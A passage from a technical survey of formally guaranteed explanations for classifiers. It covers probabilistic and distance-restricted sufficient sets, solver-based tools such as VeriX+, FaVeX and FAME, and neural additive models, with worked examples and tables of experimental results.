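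Anchors estimates the same quantity, but by sampling altered versions of real records. Researchers who want a stronger guarantee usually assume that all combinations of values are equally likely, which makes exact calculation possible for some models. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) do this for decision trees in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. Every input follows exactly one path through a tree, so a program can count the matching inputs on each path and add up the counts. In one of their examples, the features have four, four and two possible values, and a sufficient set needs two of the three features. Fixing only the third feature leaves 16 possible inputs, and 15 of them get the same prediction. The precision is 93.75%, so one feature is enough if δ = 0.93.

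### Why minimality becomes harder

The deletion algorithm works because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. But adding a feature can lower precision, as it did for the model "x1 OR x2" in the previous section. Suppose another model has two features that can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the instance is (1,1). The prediction changes if exactly one feature equals 1, and otherwise stays the same.

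| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | same | changed | same |
| x1 = 1 | changed | same | changed |
| x1 = 2 | same | changed | same |

When no feature is fixed, five of the nine inputs get the same prediction, so the precision is 5/9. Fixing only x1 = 1 leaves the middle row and lowers the precision to 1/3. Fixing only x2 = 1 also gives 1/3, while fixing both gives a precision of 1.

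Now let δ be 0.5. The deletion algorithm starts with both features. Freeing x1 would lower the precision to 1/3, so the algorithm keeps x1. It keeps x2 for the same reason and returns both features, although the empty set also meets the threshold. Izza and colleagues call such a result locally minimal, because removing any one feature lowers the precision below the threshold but removing several at once might not.

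Finding a truly subset-minimal probabilistic explanation can therefore require testing many more sets. Bassan and colleagues point out that finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which an ordinary subset-minimal explanation is easy to find. Kozachinskiy proved that the smallest probabilistic explanation is also hard to approximate for trees.

A shorter explanation can also omit features that affect the prediction. In the example, changing either feature alone reverses the prediction at (1,1), so every sufficient set must include both, but the smallest explanation for δ = 0.5 includes neither. An applicant who received this explanation could wrongly conclude that no single change would affect the decision.

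A threshold of 0.5 is unusually low, and the problem with minimality is rarer at the thresholds researchers normally use. When Izza and colleagues tested seven decision trees with δ at 0.9 or 0.95, at least 96% of each tree's locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal.

### How many features this saves

The table shows average explanation sizes for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers from the 2022 paper, and for random forests and binarized networks from *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023).

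| Model | Dataset | δ | Sufficient set | Probabilistic explanation | Average time for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | spambase (emails) | 0.95 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 s |
| Decision tree | letter (images of letters) | 0.95 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 18.3 s |
| Naive Bayes | agaricus (mushrooms) | 0.95 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 s |
| Random forest | ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.95 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 6.6 s |
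| Random forest | german (credit risk) | 0.95 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 s |
| Random forest | recidivism | 0.95 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 1.8 s |
| Binarized network | digits, 0 or 8 | 0.99 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 s |
| Binarized network | digits, 2 or 6 | 0.99 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 s |

The savings vary widely across datasets. For *ionosphere*, nearly 19 of the 21.5 features in an average sufficient set were there to rule out exceptions that made up less than 5% of matching inputs. For *letter*, allowing 5% exceptions saved almost nothing, and allowing 10% only reduced the average to 7.7 features. For *spambase*, the same change reduced the average from 3.7 to 2.4.

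The times for decision trees are for finding the smallest probabilistic explanation. A locally minimal one took about a hundredth of a second to find and was at most 0.2 features longer on average. For the digit images, a sufficient set took half a second, but the shorter explanation took up to several minutes because the solver has to estimate how many exceptions there are, whereas a sufficiency test can stop at the first. Eleven of the 100 attempts ran out of time in the test with the digits 0 and 8.

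Counting is too slow for large forests, so the 2023 method estimates their precision from random inputs. A standard inequality gives the number of samples needed for one estimate to be within t of the true precision, with a probability of at least 1 − α:

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2t²)

For a margin t of five percentage points and 95% confidence, 738 samples are enough. A margin of one point requires 18,445. The guarantee is statistical, like that of Anchors, and it applies to δ − t instead of the threshold δ. With a threshold of 95% and a margin of five points, the true precision could be as low as 90%.

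Exact counting did much better than Anchors on most of the decision trees. For *spambase*, Izza and colleagues gave Anchors uniformly sampled data so that both methods used the same distribution. The Anchors rules averaged 28 features, had a precision of 65% and took 14 minutes each. The locally minimal explanations found by exact counting averaged 3.8 features with a precision of 96.5%. On a chess dataset, Anchors was about as good as exact counting, with 3.6 features and 97.3% precision.

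### Linear models

Linear models are again easier. In an example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and the model outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 5. The instance (1,0,0,1,1) has a sum of 6. To rank the features, we calculate how much the sum would fall if each one changed: 5 for x1, 3 for x3 and 2 for x4. Changing x2 or x5 would raise the sum by 1, so they come last. Holding the features fixed in this order gives the following precisions.

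| Features held | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| x1 | 50% |
| x1, x3 | 87.5% |
| x1, x3, x4 | 100% |

With δ = 0.85, two features are enough instead of three. Adding a feature can lower precision here too. Adding x2 = 0 to {x1} lowers it from 50% to 37.5%, because x2 = 1 would have helped the sum reach 5. But Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that when all inputs are equally likely, the first k features in this ranking have the highest precision of any k features. They also proved that for linear models with independent features, every locally minimal explanation is subset-minimal.

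The remaining step is to find where the precision passes δ. Calculating the precision exactly is hard even for linear models, and sampling cannot reliably distinguish 94.9999% from 95.0001%. The algorithm by Subercaseaux and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing a new threshold at random from a small range around δ. A precision is unlikely to fall extremely close to the random threshold, so sampling can usually show which side it is on. The running time is polynomial, but for 500 features, a range of ±0.1 and a 1% risk of failure, the formula requires more than 100 million samples for each set tested. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that this already takes a lot of computation.

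A small change in the threshold δ can also greatly change the explanation's length. In the model with 1,000 features, raising δ from 0.999999 to 1 lengthens the explanation from one feature to 251. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that such jumps can happen at any threshold, with the ratio between the two lengths growing roughly as the square root of the number of features. A user who sees an explanation for only one value of δ cannot know whether a slightly different value would have made it much shorter.

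### Guarantees only near the instance

A distance-restricted explanation has no exceptions, but it covers only inputs within a distance ε of the instance. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define a set S as sufficient within ε when

for every input z in F: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S and the distance from z to x is at most ε, then f(z) = f(x).

In one example, a model takes three features, each of which can be any real number. It outputs 1 if x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and 0 otherwise. The instance is (1,1,1), with output 1. Without a distance limit, the explanation needs all three features, because a large enough increase in any one of them changes the output. If the changes to all features may add up to at most 1, fixing x1 is enough to guarantee the output, since 4x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3. A single formula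 gives the explanation for every limit.

| Total change allowed | Subset-minimal explanation |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | none needed |
| more than 0.5, up to 2 | x1 |
| more than 2 | x1, x2, x3 |

Adding a feature to a sufficient explanation still cannot make it insufficient, so the deletion algorithm returns a subset-minimal explanation. The algorithm can use existing tools as its oracle to search for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the prediction. If a tool times out while checking a feature, the algorithm keeps that feature. The explanation is still sufficient within ε but may include unnecessary features.

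This definition has become common in work on neural networks, including *FAME* (2026) and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), because it also makes larger networks manageable. *Logic-Based Explainability* describes it as giving up global validity for a local definition that these tools can handle.

If an explanation is guaranteed only for inputs within a small distance ε of the original, the reader can't apply it to cases that differ by more. A bank's next applicant will probably differ from the last by more than ε, and the explanation then implies nothing about them. Such an explanation is more useful when small changes are the main concern. For example, an engineer may want to know which pixels of a traffic sign keep its classification stable when the camera adds a little noise to the rest.

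Distance can also be hard to interpret. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) applies the method to text classifiers, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and ε limits how far those numbers may move. A reader cannot tell from ε = 0.05 which replacement words the guarantee covers. The explanations name more words as ε grows, and the solver ran out of time for some values of ε.

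### Naming groups of features

Bassan and Katz propose explanations made of bundles, which are sets of related features. The method fixes or frees a whole bundle at a time. The oracle still checks every input, so the bundles in the explanation are sufficient without exceptions or distance limits.

Dividing an image of 28 by 28 pixels into squares of 7 by 7 replaces 784 features with 16 bundles. The deletion algorithm then needs 16 oracle calls instead of 784, and a person can quickly see which squares it kept. Bassan and Katz report that bundles can make explanations both easier to interpret and faster to compute. A mild form of bundling is already common. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, for example, encode a categorical feature as several yes/no variables for the solver, but treat them as one feature in the explanation.

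Bundling features can make an explanation shorter, but some features in a named bundle may be irrelevant. If we bundle x1 with x3 in the three-feature model and leave x2 on its own, the only subset-minimal explanation at (1,1,1) is the bundle of x1 and x3. We can't drop x1 without also dropping x3, although x3 alone forces the output. Similarly, if an image has four necessary pixels in four different squares, the explanation lists only four squares but fixes all 196 pixels in them.

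Unlike the other two concessions, this one is easy to reverse. The features in the named bundles form an ordinary sufficient set, so the deletion algorithm can go on to remove single features from them. A bank could first tell an applicant that "employment history" and "existing debts" decided the case, and give the exact features on request.

Bundles also need to match what readers already know. New concepts slowed people down in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. Readers might need a definition for a bundle that an algorithm assembled from correlated features, though not for a familiar one like "existing debts".

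### Who should choose the settings?

The bank and the applicant may want different values of δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest that an applicant who asks for a precision of 95% would hardly mind 94.9997% if the explanation were shorter. The bank has to be stricter, because overstating the precision would be misleading and could cause legal problems. Their algorithm can serve both, since the user can set the range of permitted thresholds just below or just above 95%.

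A bank that can try several values of δ before answering could also pick one that leaves out an embarrassing feature. Fixing δ in advance would prevent this. The bank could instead fix the length and report the precision, as Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) do. In their illustration, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions. With a limit of two, the explanation might name only income and debt-to-income ratio, and add that the model would refuse 2% of applicants who meet both conditions. The applicant can then judge whether that is precise enough.

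But that 2% depends on the distribution. The earlier bank rule had a precision of 96.9% because it was wrong about only one of 32 possible applicants. If 40% of the real applicants who match the rule are of that one type, though, the rule is wrong for 40% of them. The high precision in the example with 1,000 features likewise assumes that the 999 small features vary independently. If they were monthly payments that most people either always make or always miss, an explanation that gives only the first feature would be wrong for everyone who always misses them.

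Even when precision is measured on representative records instead of uniform inputs, the average can hide exceptions concentrated in one group. If 2% of the applicants who match a rule are over 60, the rule can be wrong for all of them and still have 98% precision. Reporting precision separately for each group would reveal this. Excluding impossible inputs removes another source of misleading figures.

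Koriche and colleagues let the user choose how closely the sampled inputs cluster around the instance. In their distribution, each yes/no feature changes with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). With σ = 0 this is one half, so all inputs are equally likely, and larger values of σ favour inputs near the instance. Their explanations are linear formulas with at most k features that must match the model's output exactly at the instance. They proved that the share of exceptions is at most

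(1 + e^(−σ))^k

times the formula's average squared error, on a suitable scale. For seven features, this factor is 128 when σ = 0 but only about 1.4 when σ = 3. In their experiments, the explanations also had consistently fewer exceptions than LIME's.

The bound is better at high values of σ because it covers a narrower range of inputs, which can hide a failure. Suppose each feature of the model x3 OR (x1 AND x2) changes with a probability of only 10%, which corresponds to σ ≈ 2.2. The output then stays at 1 with a probability of 98.1% even if we hold no features fixed. An empty explanation would therefore pass a 95% threshold, although its precision over all inputs is only 62.5%.

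A distance limit can keep a decisive feature out of the explanation. If a bank codes a criminal record as 0 or 1 and sets ε to 0.1, no input within range has a different criminal record, so the deletion algorithm will always free that feature, even if it was the only reason for the refusal. Units also matter, because a limit of 1 lets income vary by $1 if it is recorded in dollars but by $1,000 if it is recorded in thousands of dollars.

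According to Huang and Marques-Silva, the choice of ε depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover or how much robustness the user wants. For a camera, an engineer can measure the noise and set ε accordingly. Loan applications have no such natural limit, so a lender could instead report how far each explanation extends. In Huang and Marques-Silva's example, the report would state that x1 alone is enough as long as the other features change by no more than 2 in total.

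## How large a model can be explained with a guarantee?

For an ordinary neural network, a solver can prove that an explanation is both sufficient and subset-minimal only if the network is tiny, with a few dozen ReLU units or perhaps a hundred. It can prove sufficiency alone for networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but the explanation may take more than an hour to compute and contain over half the pixels of an image. Researchers have explained larger models by designing them to be easier to explain or by accepting a weaker guarantee. Unless stated otherwise, the guarantees below are distance-restricted, meaning they cover only inputs within ε of the instance.

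### Why the solver calls get harder

The deletion algorithm makes one solver call per feature, and each feature it frees makes the later calls harder. In the first call, only one pixel of an image can vary, and few ReLU units can switch between a positive output and zero. Once the algorithm has freed 300 pixels, the solver has to check that no combination of changes to them alters the prediction, and many more units can switch. The solver may have to consider both states of each such unit separately, so the work can grow exponentially. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, the difficulty depends mainly on how many units can switch.

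The calls also have to run in sequence, because whether one pixel can be freed depends on which others are already free. For example, the model x3 OR (x1 AND x2) outputs 1 at (1,1,1), and freeing any single feature doesn't change that. A program that tested the three features separately and then freed them all would return an empty explanation, which is wrong because the model outputs 0 at (0,0,0).

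*FAME* points out that a necessary feature stays necessary when the algorithm frees other features. A program can therefore identify many necessary features in parallel, but it cannot identify superfluous ones that way.

In the early experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, explaining one digit image took about 53 seconds with a network of 15 or 20 neurons.

### Testing features in batches

VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) tests pixels one at a time in a chosen order. Its successor, VeriX+ (2024), tests them in batches, using the solver to check whether the prediction could change if a whole batch varied together. If not, it frees the batch. Otherwise it splits the batch in half and tests the halves. This is sound because a single solver call covers all the joint changes, and it gives the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one in the same order. For example, if the first 392 pixels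 of a digit image can all be freed, VeriX+ frees them with one call instead of 392.

VeriX+ also tries pixels in a different order from VeriX. It quickly estimates how far each pixel could lower the score of the predicted class, and tries the least influential first. For a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLU units, explanations averaged 737 features with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s.

FaVeX, introduced in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* in December 2025, saves time in three further ways. It stops using batches once a single pixel has failed, since later batches rarely pass. It reuses the case distinctions from the previous solver call. It searches for counterexamples near the input that came closest to changing the prediction last time, varying only the newly freed pixel. The table shows the average time per image over 100 images. All three methods used the same solver,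 one Nvidia RTX 6000 or 8000 graphics card and six processor cores.

| ReLU units | Images | One at a time, as in VeriX | Batches, as in VeriX+ | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | Digits | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | Objects and animals | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

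The three methods returned explanations of almost identical average sizes. This suggests that the solver rarely ran out of time, and that most of the explanations were subset-minimal even with 100 units. Earlier work had achieved this with 20 to 60 units.

### When the solver runs out of time

The largest network in the FaVeX experiments has 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. Its developers had trained it to keep its predictions stable under small changes, which also makes it easier to verify. With a limit of 60 seconds per solver call, a standard explanation took about four hours for a digit and seven for a CIFAR-10 image, averaged over three images each. The digit explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. They are sufficient, but any of those pixels could be superfluous, because the solver found no counterexamples and each pixel was kept only because a call had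 timed out.

For such networks, FaVeX can instead mark a pixel as "unknown" when a call times out and let it vary in later calls. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and the average time fell to 74 minutes for digits and 109 minutes for CIFAR-10. The digit explanations grew slightly to 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and the rest were unknown. The CIFAR-10 explanations had 733 pixels, 467 of them with a counterexample.

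A counterexample found this way does not prove that the pixel is necessary, because the unknown pixels changed as well. In the paper's example of a tumour classifier with nine features, the standard method returns x6, x7 and x9 and proves that they are sufficient. The new method also returns x8 and lists it among the features with a counterexample, although it is superfluous. The paper's formal definition excludes superfluous features, so the new method's output does not always satisfy that definition.

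Testing pixels in batches was less useful for the larger networks. In three of four tests, VeriX+'s method was slower than testing pixels one at a time. When an explanation has to keep most of the image, most batches fail, and the time spent testing them is wasted.

### Freeing many features with cheap bounds

*FAME*, from March 2026, replaces most of the exact solver calls with quick calculations. For each rival class, it computes a linear upper bound on how far the rival's score could rise relative to the predicted class's score. The bound shows how much each freed feature could reduce the predicted class's margin over that rival, and these amounts can be added. In an example from the paper, the predicted class has a margin of 10 over class 1 and 20 over class 2.

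| Feature freed | Margin over class 1 used up | Margin over class 2 used up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Each feature could be freed by itself, but freeing all three would use 12 points, more than the 10-point margin over class 1. FAME ranks the features by the largest share of any margin that each one uses (40% for A, 70% for B and 30% for C) and frees those with the lowest shares first, so it frees C and A and keeps B. Finding the largest batch is NP-hard when there are several rival classes. On the four small networks in the experiments, FAME's rule came within about nine features of the best batch on average and was roughly ten times as fast as an exact search.

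The formulas overestimate the range of outputs the network can produce, and the overestimate grows with the number of features that can vary. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a few features vary at once, frees a batch of at most that size, recalculates the formulas and repeats. At the end, it tests the remaining features again with the quickly computed bounds. The resulting explanation is always sufficient, but an exact solver might free more features.

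The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on an Apple M2 Pro laptop processor. The last columns show the results of using VeriX+ with an exact solver to finish FAME's explanations.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | Features left undecided | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 44 | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 104 | 114 features, 34 s |
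| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 12 | 333 features, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 220 | 322 features, 138 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. On the fourth, its explanations were longer, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. A single round of FAME gave 243 features on that network, fewer than the full procedure did, and the paper does not explain why.

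FAME first drops the features that quickly computed bounds show to be unnecessary, then uses adversarial attacks to find features that must stay. Features that neither step settles might still be superfluous, so the number of these undecided features is an upper limit on how many more could be dropped. FAME uses this number to measure its distance from a subset-minimal explanation, but the limit can be far too high. For the convolutional digit network, 104 features were undecided, but the exact solver removed only about nine. For the other three networks, it removed fewer than one on average.

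The measure also gives no information about the smallest explanation, which could consist of quite different features. On the convolutional sign network, FAME alone gave 322 features, without a proof of minimality, while the explanations that VeriX+ reduced with an exact solver averaged 338.

FAME also explained a ResNet, a network in which some connections skip layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The network has five convolutional layers and several thousand ReLU units. A single round freed an average of only 5.5 of 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476, taking about 32 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics card. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, so the gap is unknown. The explanation size is also uncertain, because the complete procedure reportedly freed only 241 pixels, even though it adds a final round of tests that can only free more. The average explanation therefore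 contained either about 550 or about 780 pixels.

### Models designed to be explained

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a different kind of model. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, one per feature, and predicts one class if the sum is at least 0 and the other if it is negative. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a smallest explanation for such a model, not just a subset-minimal one. A solver first works out how far each small network could push the sum towards the other class if its feature varied. The solver calls are quick because each network has only one input, and they can run in parallel. They only need to be precise enough to rank the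 features.

As with linear models, freeing the least harmful features first leaves as few features as possible in the explanation. The ranking also allows a binary search for how many features can be freed, because if freeing the first 16 could change the prediction, freeing the first 20 could too. With 30 features, the search needs about five calls on the whole model, compared with 30 for the deletion algorithm.

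The table shows average sizes and times for three datasets. "Sensitivity order" means that the deletion algorithm tried the features with the least effect on the output first.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
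| Home equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On the breast cancer data, the deletion algorithm's explanations were about four times as long as the smallest ones. In the 2018 experiments with small networks, the largest average ratio was 1.32. Timeouts may explain part of the difference, because the deletion algorithm keeps any feature that the solver cannot resolve in time. On the credit data, a good feature order removed almost the whole gap between the deletion algorithm's explanations and the smallest ones.

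People usually interpret additive models by plotting each small network's output at a series of points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether such sampling could replace the solver by substituting 1,000 evenly spaced samples for every solver call. Explanations took only five to seven seconds, but just 31% were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home equity data. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points that changes the prediction.

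Additive models cannot represent a rule such as "debt matters only if income is low", because each feature contributes separately. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that also include small networks for groups of features, such as pairs. It proves that finding a smallest explanation then becomes as hard in the worst case as for general neural networks, even if the groups never exceed a fixed size.

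The difficulty comes from features that belong to several groups. In one example from the paper, x2 feeds into two networks, and the other features, x1 and x3, are fixed. If x2 = 0, the networks output −2 and 3. If x2 = 1, they output 3 and −2. The sum is 1 either way, so x1 and x3 are sufficient. But each network's worst output is −2, and adding these gives −4, a sum that can never occur.

One solution is to add up the worst cases anyway. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain features that a more exact test would drop. These explanations were shorter on average than those from both versions of the deletion algorithm on only four of nine tabular datasets.

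The other solution is to limit how much the groups overlap. If groups that share features form separate blocks of only a few features each, the method can add the blocks' worst cases without error and find an explanation of the smallest possible size. With this restriction, the explanations were the shortest on all nine datasets, and the method was the fastest on seven. On a German credit dataset, the explanations contained 31% of the features and took 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 55% and 27 minutes for the better of the two deletion orders.

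However, the blocks cannot grow much. On a bicycle rental dataset, moving from pairs to groups of four raised the maximum block size from four features to six and the model's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The method solved every case with pairs and groups of three, but groups of four were much harder.

### Explanations that a network learns to give

Networks can also learn to produce their own explanations. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues trained networks with two outputs, a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

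prediction error + λ · (error after changing the other features) + ξ · (size of the explanation)

To compute the middle term, the training program keeps the named features, changes the others and runs the network again. It can choose the changes with an adversarial attack, draw them at random or use one fixed replacement. A larger ξ makes the explanations shorter, but they fail more often.

The table shows results for attacks within a distance of 0.12. "Passed" means that an attack on the other pixels did not change the prediction.

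| Images | Network | Pixels named | Passed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | ResNet50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

These networks, except perhaps the one for digits, are far too large for exact solvers, and each explanation takes less than a thousandth of a second. But the network has only learned to select features that usually suffice, and there is no proof that they do for a particular image. Nearly a fifth of the ImageNet explanations failed.

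The true failure rates may also be higher, because an attack can miss a counterexample that a solver would find. In the same attack-based test, 97.5% of Anchors' explanations of digits passed, but in the solver-based test described earlier, 25% were sufficient. The two studies used different networks and settings, so the gap doesn't measure how much attacks miss, but it is a reason not to treat the pass rates as proof that the explanations are sufficient.

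A single solver call could check a learned explanation of a small network's prediction, as XPlainer does for heuristic explanations, but no such check is practical yet for a ResNet50.

### Guarantees that cover less

Another way to reduce the work is to rule out only one alternative class. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, argue that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks pixels by how strongly they could push the prediction towards the dangerous class. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all vary within ε without the model predicting that class. This takes only about ten solver calls for 784 pixels.

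ViTaX guarantees that the model will not reclassify the stop sign as a 60 km/h sign if the pixels ViTaX identifies change slightly and the others stay the same. Those pixels are not a sufficient set, and the guarantee does not rule out a change to a third class.

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) instead computes explanations from a sample of a model's inputs and outputs, without access to the model's internals, which may contain sensitive information. Once someone has collected the sample, the size of the model no longer affects the computation, so the approach could be used even with a very large model.

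The same logic applies with the sample in place of the input space. For each feature, the deletion algorithm goes through the sample once instead of calling a solver, but finding the smallest explanation can still be hard.

The guarantee then covers only the sampled inputs, as with nuSHAP. A small sample is more likely to miss an exception. An explanation also passes automatically if it matches no sampled input except the instance itself.

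A fresh random sample can put a likely upper limit on the share of matching inputs that are exceptions to such an explanation. If that share is p, the chance of seeing no exceptions among N matches is (1 − p)^N. With 300 matches and no exceptions, a user can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of matching inputs are exceptions. The user can't use the original sample for this, because the algorithm chose the explanation to fit it.

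### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder for solvers than the networks above. They multiply internal signals together and use softmax steps between layers, so the ReLU encoding does not describe them. FaVeX's experiments cover only ReLU networks, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* says that explaining other architectures at scale will require better verification techniques. Earlier work gave guaranteed explanations for text classifiers, but only within small distances that are hard to translate into changes in wording.

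Bassan and colleagues applied their training method to BERT, a transformer from 2018 that is tiny by current standards. One version learned to select words that preserve the prediction when a neutral "mask" symbol replaces all the others. For film reviews, it selected 29% of the words, and the prediction stayed the same in 98% of cases. This can be checked for a given review by running the model once, because there is only one altered text to test. But the check doesn't show whether the prediction would stay the same if other words replaced the masked ones.

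In a second version, the explanations had to hold when the other words were replaced at random. They contained 50% of the words in a film review and passed 96% of the tests. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they contained 54% of the words and passed 95%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both tasks. A solver would have to cover every possible replacement, and with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, two free positions alone allow 900 million combinations.

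As of late 2026, the solver-based results cover only models much smaller than those most people use. The largest network in these experiments with a proved sufficient set has 17.2 million parameters, and its explanations are too long to read. The prospects are better for decisions based on a few dozen recorded facts, such as loan approvals, where an additive model can give a smallest explanation within minutes.
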